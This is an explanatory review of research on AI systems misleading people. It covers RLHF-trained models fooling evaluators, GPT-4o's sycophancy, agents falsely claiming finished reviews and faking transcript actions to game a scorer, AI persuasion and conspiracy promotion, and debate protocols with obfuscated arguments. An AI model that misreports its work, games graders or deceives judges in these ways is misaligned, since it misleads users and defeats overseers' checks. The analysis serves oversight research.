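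The researchers trained two versions of the question-answering model, each with a different reward model. One reward model predicted people's verdicts on arguments of this kind. The other was more general and was trained on comparisons of chatbots' answers made by users of a website. For programming, there were too few human judgments to train a reward model, so the researchers instead rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests. In a pilot study, people had checked programs in a similar way, using an average of 2.4 simple tests. The rule's verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with evaluators' judgments, almost as high as the correlation of 0.63 between evaluators.

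Thirty-five experienced readers judged the answers. They could consult the passage and had three minutes for each answer. Ten students who knew Python judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could run it. They earned more money for correct verdicts, and they didn't know whether an answer came from before or after the training.

Wen and colleagues reported how often the model was correct, how often people approved its answers, how often people misjudged them, and the false positive rate, which is the share of wrong answers that people accepted as right. An invented example with 100 answers shows how these measures can diverge.

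| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 50 | 50 |
| Right answers approved | 35 | 35 |
| Wrong answers approved | 20 | 30 |
| Approval | 55% | 65% |
| Evaluation error | 35% | 45% |
| False positive rate | 40% | 60% |

A developer who looked only at approval would see a ten-point improvement, although the model was no better at the task and people had become worse at judging it. The real results followed this pattern, with correctness barely changing in any of the three cases.

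| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Evaluation error, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

In the first row, people were wrong more often than if they had tossed a coin. The error rate rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the case, so the change did not come from a few gullible people. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the models for being correct, correctness improved and wrong answers misled people much less often. The problem was therefore what the training rewarded, not reinforcement learning itself.

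### How the wrong answers changed

The question-answering model invented evidence both before and after training, but the evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant before training and fitted the argument afterwards. One answer included made-up economic statistics, and an evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. The trained model also picked out real phrases from the passage that seemed to support the wrong answer, which could mislead even someone who checked them. Its arguments contained fewer contradictions, and their errors of cause and effect were harder to spot.

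After training, wrong programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes people look for first. Evaluators relied more on running their own tests, which the programs often passed. In one case, the program written before training passed 58.3% of the full test suite but typically failed the first test an evaluator tried. The program written after training passed only 26.8% of the suite but passed every test the evaluators wrote.

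Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the wrong programs from the model's internal activity. A similar method had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code. Wen and colleagues' method did little better than guessing on the RLHF model, so a detector that catches planted deception may miss errors that became convincing through ordinary optimization.

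### Missing passages and a short time limit

The main objection is that the question-answering model usually had no way to find the right answer. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that during training the model received only about the first tenth of a typical passage. They asked GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened passages, and it judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened ones lacked the necessary information. The reward model saw none of the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the text.

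When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the model learned to choose the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time, so in effect it was arguing for a fixed side instead of answering the questions. They then gave both models the full passages, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it went from about 52% to 50%.

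They conclude that the missing text was entirely responsible for the original pattern, but their results don't show that it was the only cause. When they removed the text again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the older model or the original instructions must also have contributed. Their definition of the problem also required accuracy to fall, so it excludes a model that becomes more persuasive while its accuracy stays near chance, even though such a model could still mislead people. They did not repeat the tests with human evaluators.

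Wen and colleagues replied that the flaws in the reward models were intentional, because people with little time can't check long documents either. They added that shortened inputs are common where computing power is limited. Chandna and colleagues point out that the original paper did not mention these choices, and that human judges in the earlier work it followed had debates or verified quotations to help them. The paper had presented its training as standard practice, and the critics are right to dispute that, because a developer who wanted correct answers would try to let the model read the passage.

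But the evaluators did have the passage, and the arguments still misled them. The persuasive habits the model learned against a judge that couldn't check anything also worked on people who could do some checking. The experiment is therefore better evidence about what happens when a model can't find the truth than about RLHF in general. Debate is meant for hard questions, where models may often be unable to find the truth.

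This criticism applies less to the programming result. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun that training, but they doubt that these flaws explain most of the effect.

Evaluators also had only three minutes, although a passage of 5,000 tokens has roughly 3,700 words and would take about 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. They used all three minutes both before and after the model was trained. Programmers spent 558 seconds on the trained model's programs, compared with 540 before training, and still made more mistakes. The limits were the same for both versions of the model, so they can't explain the increase in mistakes by themselves. But more time might have reduced or eliminated it, and Wen and colleagues did not vary the limits.

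### Flattery in a released model

Training on human approval has also had unwanted effects in a released product. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

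OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained the failure. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI did not isolate the effect of the ratings, but it thought that user feedback had probably made the problem worse.

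The checks before release failed for a related reason. The update did well on automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. But that trial measured approval, so it was poorly suited to catching a model that had become too good at winning approval. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off but did not identify flattery as the cause. OpenAI released the update anyway and began withdrawing it three days after the release was complete.

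This case doesn't depend on a reward model that lacked access to the evidence. Chandna and colleagues themselves accept that training on users' feedback has produced misleading behaviour in real products. But flattering users is a different failure from giving them a convincing wrong answer. Many users who pressed the button may have correctly reported that they enjoyed the reply, and OpenAI's mistake was to treat enjoyment as a sign of quality.

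*Machine Bullshit (2025)* links approval more directly to empty language. After RLHF, evaluators gave the top rating to more than 80% of a model's responses, a large increase. In a marketplace test, the model also used more empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims and statements that were literally true but misleading.

### Claims of finished work

Current models often do long tasks as agents, reading files, running programs and then reporting what they did. People who rely on the report may never look at the work. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve recent models sets of files to review and compared their reports with records of which files they had opened. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file entirely unread. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the report was misleading: it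 claimed a full review or did not disclose the gap. The rate of misleading reports among incomplete runs ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for the smallest GPT-5.6 model tested.

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. The study used only five scenarios, which the researchers had made demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce false claims.

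Reports from ordinary work are more accurate but still often wrong. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) checked 435 reports from real programming sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. In a separate set of cases, where a user had objected and the agent had admitted the error, most of the disputed claims overstated success. In one case, an agent said it had fixed a database, and the user discovered that the claim was false only when the same errors came back. Neither study measured how many false reports people believed.

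It is also unclear how much of this comes from training on approval. Smyth and colleagues suggest that graders may reward a convincing report whether or not the work is complete, and they cite OpenAI's explanation that graders had rewarded attempts by an earlier model, o3, that looked successful. But they did not test this. Alternatively, the training tasks may have been so easy that models always finished them and never learned to distinguish finishing a task from claiming to have finished it. OpenAI had responded to o3's false claims by training on impossible tasks and rewarding admissions of failure, but the later GPT-5.6 models were still misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews.

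Ryan Greenblatt describes similar behaviour in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 essay from Redwood Research. It draws on his own use of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 for unusually difficult work. He found that the models' write-ups sometimes convinced other AI systems reviewing them, occasionally even when he had told the reviewer which kind of cheating to look for. But when he asked a model directly whether it had followed all the instructions, it typically said no. At least with these models, it seems that a specific question can recover information that a write-up leaves out.

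Checking the full record instead of the summary is a stronger safeguard, but an optimizer may learn to manipulate the record too. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, which evaluates AI systems, into a 2026 incident. OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems while trying to game a test. Some agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts and experimented with ways to tamper with them. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear signs of faked actions.

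### Known weaknesses, noticed late

Researchers had foreseen most of these exploits in general terms. Wen and colleagues predicted their main result and already knew that people tend to approve of assertive, flattering or long answers. The programs that passed evaluators' own tests came closest to being a new exploit, because those tests were not used in training. But the training had rewarded passing simple tests, which are the kind people write. OpenAI had discussed the risk of flattery for some time before the update but did not test for it in the release process.

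Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in 2026 that it had found "a surprising number of cases" in which Claude Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. But overconfidence is a familiar fault, and the report does not describe a new way of misleading people.

The lack of unfamiliar exploits is only modestly reassuring, because researchers mostly explained what they found by reading answers and asking evaluators about them. Wen and colleagues warn that developers who check a few answers can be misled just as evaluators are. Comparing approval with correctness can reveal that something is misleading people even if nobody can identify it, but developers can't make this comparison for the questions on which they most need human judgment, because they don't know the correct answers.

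## AI persuaders against expert humans

Training on approval can make a model's answers more convincing even if nobody intends it. Other researchers have told models to change people's minds and measured how well they succeed. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) compared AI with laypeople who had a financial incentive to persuade. For *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues recruited the best human persuaders they could find. An AI that beats experts may be exploiting weaknesses in human judgment that the experts missed, or it may just be better at ordinary argument.

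### Debating champions and canvassers

The study consists of four preregistered experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three experiments, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with one of ten proposals on British policy, such as keeping the monarchy or raising the state pension age. They then exchanged text messages for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI model arguing for the proposal, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics, and the persuasive effect is the difference in final agreement between the two groups.

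The AI persuaders, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, were instructed to persuade by supplying information. The human persuaders in the first experiment were random laypeople, elite debaters and the winners of a persuasion tournament. The tournament started with 1,154 people, who competed over four rounds to change strangers' opinions. All the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the ten proposals, picking those they expected to argue best, and did about eight hours of paid research. They and the tournament winners also earned a bonus of about £8 per conversation, which depended on how they did relative to the AI.

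In the third experiment, the human persuaders were professional canvassers who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers. They received the proposals a week in advance.

| Persuaders | Number | Hourly pay | Top prize | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | £12 | £10 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | £24 | £1,000 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
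| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | £1,000 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | £1,000 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Skill clearly helped, since the debaters moved opinions nearly twice as far as random laypeople did, but the AI moved them further, by about 13 points. Even the best individuals do not seem to have matched it. The highest estimate for any person in the first two experiments was 9.9 points. Hackenburg and colleagues had adjusted unusual results towards the group average, which makes it harder for anyone to stand out, but they also repeated the analysis without that adjustment. Only three of 318 estimates were then significantly above the AI's, fewer than the 16 or so that chance could produce.

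The AI's lead was larger among people who started out less favourable to the proposal and slightly smaller among people who knew more about the issue.

### Slowing the AI down

In the second experiment, researchers tried to close the gap by training the humans and restricting the AI. 43 of the debaters trained in two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could talk to the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions and see how far each of their conversations had shifted the other person's opinion. They could also see what the AI would have written at any point in those conversations.

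Afterwards, the debaters wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more claims that someone could fact-check. Their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could be chance. Measured against the AI in the same experiment, they had trailed by 6.0 points before the coaching and trailed by 4.1 after it. (The smaller gap of 4.6 in the table compares them with the AI's average over all three experiments.)

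Restricting the AI worked better. In the first experiment, the debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write a reply of 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. The researchers now made the AI wait about 92 seconds and aim for an average of 51 words. Models follow instructions about length only loosely, so the researchers reset the requested length every day to correct for earlier errors. If the AI's messages had averaged 60 words when half of the conversations were finished, for example, the rest had to average

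(51 − 0.5 × 60) / 0.5 = 42 words

The estimated difference between the restricted AI and the coached debaters was 0.0 points (95% confidence interval: −1.7 to 1.6). The unrestricted AI beat the restricted one by 4.2 points.

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI's advantage to how much information it supplied. The restriction cut the number of checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Participants' ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned fell by about 12 points, roughly twice as much as their ratings of feeling understood or enjoying the conversation. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in the average effect. Once the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, whether the persuader was an AI made no significant difference.

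This is good evidence that throughput matters, but it does not isolate the effect of the claims, because the restriction reduced speed and length together, and a 51-word message also has less room to explain a point or answer an objection. The 89% figure describes a small number of group averages, not individual conversations. The chat rules also slowed the human persuaders, who couldn't paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply.

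The AI and the debaters tied when their messages were the same length, so if the AI had a way to manipulate people that the debaters lacked, it gained no measurable benefit from it at that length. Such a method might require longer messages, but the simpler explanation is that the AI used the same method as the debaters and supplied more material.

### Donations to Save the Children

The fourth experiment measured charitable donations. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a fundraising firm, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The firm's team had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. The canvassers again earned £140 an hour and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI had instructions to explain what a donation would achieve.

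The AI raised the average donation by 17.2 pence over the control group, and the canvassers raised it by 6.4 pence. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore call the AI nearly three times as effective, but this ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' effect was barely distinguishable from zero. The 10.8 pence difference between the two was much clearer, with a 95% confidence interval from 6.4 to 15.1 pence.

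Participants also rated the AI above the canvassers on seven possible reasons for giving, including emotional appeal and anticipated regret, although its instructions covered only one of them. Because the ratings were so uniform, they may reflect a generally good impression of the AI more than seven separate skills. Canvassers may also depend on voice and physical presence, which they can't use in a text chat.

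The effects faded over time. In September 2026, the researchers contacted the participants again and offered those from the donation experiment a new £1 bonus. After a median of four and a half months, they could no longer detect an effect on donations. The effects on policy opinions had shrunk substantially, whether the persuader was a person or an AI.

### Training a model to persuade

The AI in these experiments followed a strategy that an earlier, larger study had identified. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. They compared eight sets of instructions, including ones to tell stories or appeal to the participant's moral values. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was told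 only to be as persuasive as possible. Giving the model personal information about the participant added less than half a point.

Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, a language model wrote at least 12 candidate replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. They report that this added 2.3 points to a baseline of 7.3 for openly available models, but only 0.6 points to a baseline of 9.8 for commercial ones. The commercial models may have produced such similar candidates that choosing among them made little difference. The same method raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, at least matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

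Accuracy tended to fall as persuasion rose. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to supply information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. Training that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

| Change | Persuasive effect | Share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing replies with the reward model (open models) | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
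| Training on the most persuasive past conversations (open models) | +0.3, not significant | +4.9 points |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |

The models' persuasiveness does not seem to have come from false claims. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to fabricate information, it was no more persuasive, though this was a weak test because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. Across the whole study, however, conversations with more false claims were no more persuasive than others with the same total number of claims. The errors may therefore be a by-product of pushing a model to produce more claims than it can support. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods would move opinions by 15.9 points, with 22 claims per conversation, about 30% of them inaccurate. Conversations across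 all conditions averaged fewer than six claims, 16% of them inaccurate.

Newer models may make even more claims per message. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) used the same persuasion instructions on 60 of these issues and counted 2.01 claims per message, nearly three times the earlier figure of 0.70. A newer model is the most obvious explanation, though the study did not compare models directly.

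Of all this work, the reward model is the most similar to the adversarial searches on images. The replies it ranked highest contained somewhat more claims, which is a familiar tactic. But picking the best of 12 or 20 ordinary replies is a limited search. The study did not try training a model for thousands of rounds against the same predictions, which could produce replies much less like anything a person would write.

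### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

If people can tell good evidence from bad, a persuader arguing for the truth should have an advantage. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of AI persuasion, gives reasons for and against expecting one. Human reasoning may have evolved partly to scrutinise misleading claims. But a dishonest persuader can choose whatever sounds best, without being limited to the facts. One way to test this is to have the same model argue for each side.

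The best-known evidence for a beneficial effect comes from Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, who reported in 2024 that conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by about a fifth. Participants first described a theory they believed and why they believed it, so the model could respond to their particular reasons. The reduction lasted at least two months.

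Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, then ran two experiments with 2,193 people, changing one feature at a time to find the cause of the effect. The effect persisted when they told participants that the AI would try to change their minds, when they presented the conversation as a debate, and when they replaced the conversation with a single tailored message. It fell substantially only when they instructed the AI to persuade without facts or arguments. The finding about warnings may not apply to other topics, since *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* reports that disclosing persuasive intent reduces persuasion.

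Halving the length of the replies made little difference either, which casts some doubt on the idea that persuasion depends on volume. A few facts that answer a person's own reasons may persuade as well as a long list. This is still compatible with the result of the contest with debaters, because the restricted AI there had to cut its messages by more than 80% and also wait before sending them.

Models can promote conspiracy theories in much the same way. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked people to name a theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned a model to argue for or against it. A version of GPT-4o without safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points and lowered it by 12.1, but the difference between the two effects could be due to chance. The standard version, with safeguards, raised belief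 by 11.9 points and lowered it by 12.9. An automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false, so on average the model moved people about as far away from the truth as towards it.

One participant, for example, was 49% confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. GPT-4o supported the theory with invented evidence, and the participant's confidence rose to 99%. A second conversation then corrected the false claims, and their confidence fell to 10%.

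Truth did have some advantages. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard arguments against a theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it. In a later experiment, hearing a theory criticised made people much more willing to post against it, but hearing it defended barely increased their willingness to post in its favour.

Corrections also worked well. After the first experiment, the researchers told the misled participants that the AI had deceived them and gave them a second conversation that rebutted its false claims. Belief fell to 5.8 points below its starting level. The researchers vouched for this correction and it came last, advantages that an opponent in a debate would lack.

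### Misleading people with accurate claims

An instruction to use only accurate arguments made GPT-4o much worse at promoting conspiracy theories. It raised belief by 4.6 points when arguing for them, but still lowered belief by 11.0 points when arguing against them. Part of the drop came from the 15% of conversations in which the model did not argue for the theory as instructed, often because it ended up arguing against the theory while presenting the facts. In conversations where it did argue for the theory, its effect was 64% of the standard version's.

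Accurate claims can suggest a false conclusion. A model can mention that a government once ran a secret programme and leave out that the programme had nothing to do with the theory. Most of the claims in favour of the theories were accurate even without the instruction. Among the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief still rose by 10.7 points with the model without safeguards and 11.5 with the standard one. Checking each claim separately would miss much of the deception.

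The results also depend on the model. When Costello and colleagues tested four newer models and allowed them to invent evidence, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 substantially raised belief in the theory. GPT-5.2 mostly refused or argued against it, and belief fell by 14 points. Developers can apparently make a model favor true claims, but an adversary can't be relied on to do so.

### Questions with known answers

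Most of the conspiracy theories were false, but the participants chose them and their details varied. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) used 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and facts. Students in a preliminary test got only 47% right. Participants answered all 30, then discussed five with an AI that argued for an assigned answer, whether or not it was correct.

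When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, they came to follow a consistently right AI 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without this feedback, they followed the right one 38% of the time and the wrong one 48% of the time, and the researchers concluded that the two were equally persuasive.

Arguing for the truth helped only when participants were already very confident in their own answers. Flattery was the persuader's tactic most closely associated with success. A compliment to the reader has no bearing on a physics problem, so flattery fits the definition of an exploit better than anything in the political experiments. However, Jones and colleagues did not test its effect by adding or removing compliments.

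### When volume becomes an exploit

Giving someone many relevant facts is ordinary argument if the facts are true and fairly chosen, and people who change their minds because of them have not been fooled. But if the number of claims sways people whether or not the claims are true, a persuader can exploit this by inventing more evidence. The conspiracy experiments suggest that people often can't tell these two kinds of persuasion apart during a conversation. In the contests with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues found that some models were more accurate on average than their human rivals and others were far less accurate.

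A large number of facts can mislead readers even when every fact is true. Suppose 40 sound facts support a policy and 40 count against it. A human debater has time to present 12 of the supporting facts and an AI has time for 37, and neither mentions the facts against the policy. If readers respond to the number of facts, the AI will persuade them more, although the balance of evidence is the same in both cases. Readers who took this selection into account would be less persuaded, since any persuader with enough time could list 37 facts.

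The political experiments can't show how often people were fooled, because policy questions such as whether to keep the monarchy depend partly on values and have no agreed answer. Larger donations can't show this either, because someone who gives 17 pence more to Save the Children after hearing accurate facts about its work may have made a better decision.

No opponent answered the AI in any of these experiments. An opponent could have named some of the 40 facts on the other side. *This House Debates AI* provides a rough comparison. It matched Llama 3.1 405B against 20 experienced debaters in 100 formal debates, and raters gave the model 51.2% of the wins. The older model and the different measure of success could explain why the AI won only about half the time.

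In a debate between two AI systems, neither side would have the speed advantage that the AI had over the human experts. The judge would still read and check claims at human speed, so limiting the length of each side's statements would protect the judge more than a fast opponent would.

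## False arguments in debates before a human judge

The AI systems that out-persuaded debating champions did so with nobody arguing against them. In a debate, a second AI system argues the other side, and it can win by showing the judge a trick its opponent has used.

### Why lying should be harder

A liar has to keep a false story consistent with itself and with any facts the judge can check, while the opponent needs to find only one contradiction. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which two players see a photograph of a cat or a dog and the judge doesn't. If the photograph shows a cat, the honest player might draw a thin rectangle and say that its centre is the cat's green eye. The liar answers that the animal is a dog playing in grass and that the green patch is a blade of grass. The honest player replies that a blade of grass would also make the top or bottom of the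 rectangle green. The judge can then settle the dispute by checking a single pixel. In informal games, the honest player usually won.

The debate is a zero-sum game, so one debater's gain is the other's loss and each has a reason to expose the other's lies. If both were instead rewarded whenever both appeared honest, they could earn that reward by telling lies that agree with each other, because the designers have no independent way to recognise honesty. The zero-sum rule doesn't force either debater to lie, since they choose their own answers and may choose the same one.

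The argument assumes that the debaters are about equally capable, which developers can arrange by using two copies of one model. It also assumes that an accurate accusation will persuade the judge, but the scientists in Project Alpha received a magician's warnings long before they acted on them.

### What the designers said about judges

Irving and colleagues did not assume that people would be good judges. If a debater opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, the opponent's reply may rest on premises that the judge rejects, even though both debaters accept them. They expected strong debaters to learn to influence the judge's bias, which would help if the bias is easier to reduce than to amplify, and do harm otherwise. They were less worried about judges who end up undecided, but warned that "successful lies could be disastrous". They thought one short sentence was unlikely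 to take control of a person's judgment, so limiting the length of statements would give the opponent time to point out the attempt.

Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, describe debate as an amplifier of a judge's strengths and weaknesses. Debate could help judges reach better conclusions than they would alone if they drop a bias once someone points it out, but if they welcome misleading evidence for what they already think, debaters would be rewarded for supplying more of it. Irving and Askell therefore suggest that debate may work only with judges above some threshold of ability, though they call this an intuition and did not know whether people are above it.

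In one of their own trials, a debate between experts on theoretical computer science, the lay judge misunderstood the question and picked the liar. The honest expert didn't notice the misunderstanding, so never corrected it. In a second debate, the judge could ask questions throughout, and everyone who judged it identified the liar.

Irving and Askell were also cautious about wins by the honest player, because a weak judge can look strong against a poor liar. People may be reluctant or unpractised liars, and a judge can catch them in ways that would not work on an AI system, such as by asking both players to name as many details of a picture as they can in 15 seconds.

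### How much the opponent has to cancel

A simple model shows what the opponent has to achieve. It is only an illustration, and nobody has measured its quantities. Suppose that the truth gives the honest debater an advantage *a*, and that the honest and dishonest debaters' exploits add *h* and *d* to their own sides. The chance of a correct verdict is then

1 / (1 + e^−(*a* + *h* − *d*))

| Situation, with *a* = 1 | *h* | *d* | Chance of a correct verdict |
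|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides use equally strong exploits | 2 | 2 | 0.73 |
| Nobody answers the dishonest exploit | 0 | 2 | 0.27 |
| The opponent cancels half of it | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| The opponent cancels three quarters of it | 0 | 0.5 | 0.62 |

The opponent doesn't have to cancel the exploit completely, but must make its effect smaller than the advantage of being right. In this example, exposing half of the exploit leaves the judge no more accurate than a coin toss.

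Irving and colleagues suggested that a majority vote of several judges might help, but a vote also amplifies mistakes that the judges share. If 11 independent judges each have a 0.73 chance of reaching the correct verdict, the majority has about a 0.95 chance, but if each judge has a 0.27 chance, the majority has only about a 0.05 chance.

The effects of an exploit equally available to both debaters, such as a confident tone, may cancel out. Other exploits favour one side. For example, flattering a judge's existing opinion helps only the debater who agrees with it, and confusing the judge is more useful to a debater with no good argument.

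### Tricks in OpenAI's physics debates

In the second half of 2019, OpenAI followed its informal trials with a research project on debates between people. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes debates about short but confusing physics problems, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. The researchers wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. Early free-form debates did not work reliably, even when very capable, motivated judges spent about an hour on them.

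The dishonest debaters won in several ways, and the researchers changed the rules in response. The table combines the rule changes from that account with those Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (December 2020).

| Dishonest tactic | Change to the rules |
|---|---|
| Ignoring questions and steering the debate away from weak points | Each round narrows the debate to one disputed claim, and the last round decides the winner. |
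| Making true claims that together suggest something false | The opponent can dispute whether the claims support the answer. |
| Changing the meaning of a vague statement | The opponent can cross-examine the debater who made it. |
| Returning to the same question endlessly | Choosing the next topic costs a debater part of its score. |
| Claiming to be more certain than the evidence allows | A scoring formula penalises confident errors heavily. |

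Ambiguity was one of the hardest problems. In a debate about an iceberg with an air bubble, the dishonest debater argued that the iceberg's displacement increases when the air escapes, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means the ice alone, its displacement does increase, but this doesn't show that the water spills over. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase would make the water spill over, but there is no increase. The dishonest debater could switch to whichever meaning answered the latest objection, and the honest debater struggled to explain the switch in the few words available.

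Cross-examination deals with this by questioning a copy of the debater, saved at the moment it made the statement. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument the opponent will attack, so it can't tailor its answer to the attack. If copies consistently say that "the iceberg" means the ice alone, the opponent attacks the step from displacement to spilling. If they give different answers, the opponent shows the judge the contradiction. Human debaters can't be copied, so they went back and replayed the debate whenever an answer surprised the other side. The researchers also designed a version in which an absent teammate would answer instead, but had not tested it.

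The scoring change fixed a fault in the game, which had rewarded exaggerated confidence. Suppose a claim is 98% likely to be true, and the honest debater says so while the other says 99.99%. The exaggerated figure looks better whenever the claim turns out to be true, so under the old scoring the exaggerator would win 98% of the time. Under the new scoring, each debater receives the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. The exaggerator then gains 0.02 points on its opponent when the claim is true but loses about 5.3 when it is false, so on average it does worse than the honest debater.

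Debaters evaded questions and shifted the meaning of words, as politicians and lawyers also do. Each new debate rule could create another loophole. For example, ambiguity became a serious problem after the researchers restricted debates to narrow claims of at most 250 characters.

### One flaw in a hundred steps

The revised rules did not solve another problem, which Barnes and Christiano call obfuscated arguments. The dishonest debater makes a long argument that both sides know contains a mistake, but neither knows where it is. The honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

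Such arguments are easy to build. To defend a false conclusion, a debater picks a statement that nobody present can settle, then claims that the statement is true and that, if it is, so is the conclusion. Exactly one of these claims is false, but the opponent can't tell which without settling the statement. The debater can divide each claim again in a similar way, so after seven rounds there are 128 claims, only one of which is false.

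Suppose an argument has 100 steps, all of them necessary, and one is wrong. An honest debater who knows where the mistake is can lead the judge to it in about seven rounds by repeatedly choosing the half that contains it. An honest debater who doesn't know must guess in every round and has about a 1% chance of reaching it.

Checking a random sample of an argument's steps hardly helps a judge decide whether the argument is sound. If a 100-step argument is equally likely to be sound or to contain one mistake, and the judge finds nothing wrong with ten steps picked at random, the chance that it is sound rises only to 53%. It reaches 67% after 50 steps and 91% after 90. If there were time to check that many steps, the debaters could write out their whole arguments and have someone check every line, and the debate would be unnecessary.

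The judge can't reject every long argument, because a true answer may also need 100 steps. A dishonest opponent can then claim that one of those steps must be wrong without saying which. To the judge, this debate looks almost the same as one in which a step really is wrong.

Elizabeth Barnes ran into this problem while playing both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. She was confident that, ignoring friction, the water had to squirt equally far from both pipes, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But an argument from Bernoulli's principle, which relates the speed of a fluid to its pressure, seemed to show that one pipe would squirt farther, and she could not find the mistake. Barnes and Christiano later found that they could build obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying.

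A judge can accept such an argument without being gullible or biased. They may assess every step they see correctly, and a perfectly rational judge with the same time and information would face the same difficulty. The argument stops being persuasive once someone points out the faulty step. An exploit of the judge's psychology, however, can keep working after it is exposed, as when students' estimates stayed too high after a warning about the ID number. Better debate rules may therefore solve the problem of finding the flaw without making people any harder to manipulate.

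People trusted longer explanations from language models more, even though the extra text did not help them recognise right answers. A judge might therefore trust a false argument more because it is long, and the length might also make its mistake harder to find.

### Asking for probabilities instead of objections

Under earlier debate rules, an argument stood unless the opponent could find its mistake. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes which side has to find a mistake. One debater, the prover, divides its answer into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, states how likely each claim is to be true. The prover then has to pick one of these probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If neither side can find a flaw, the estimator wins.

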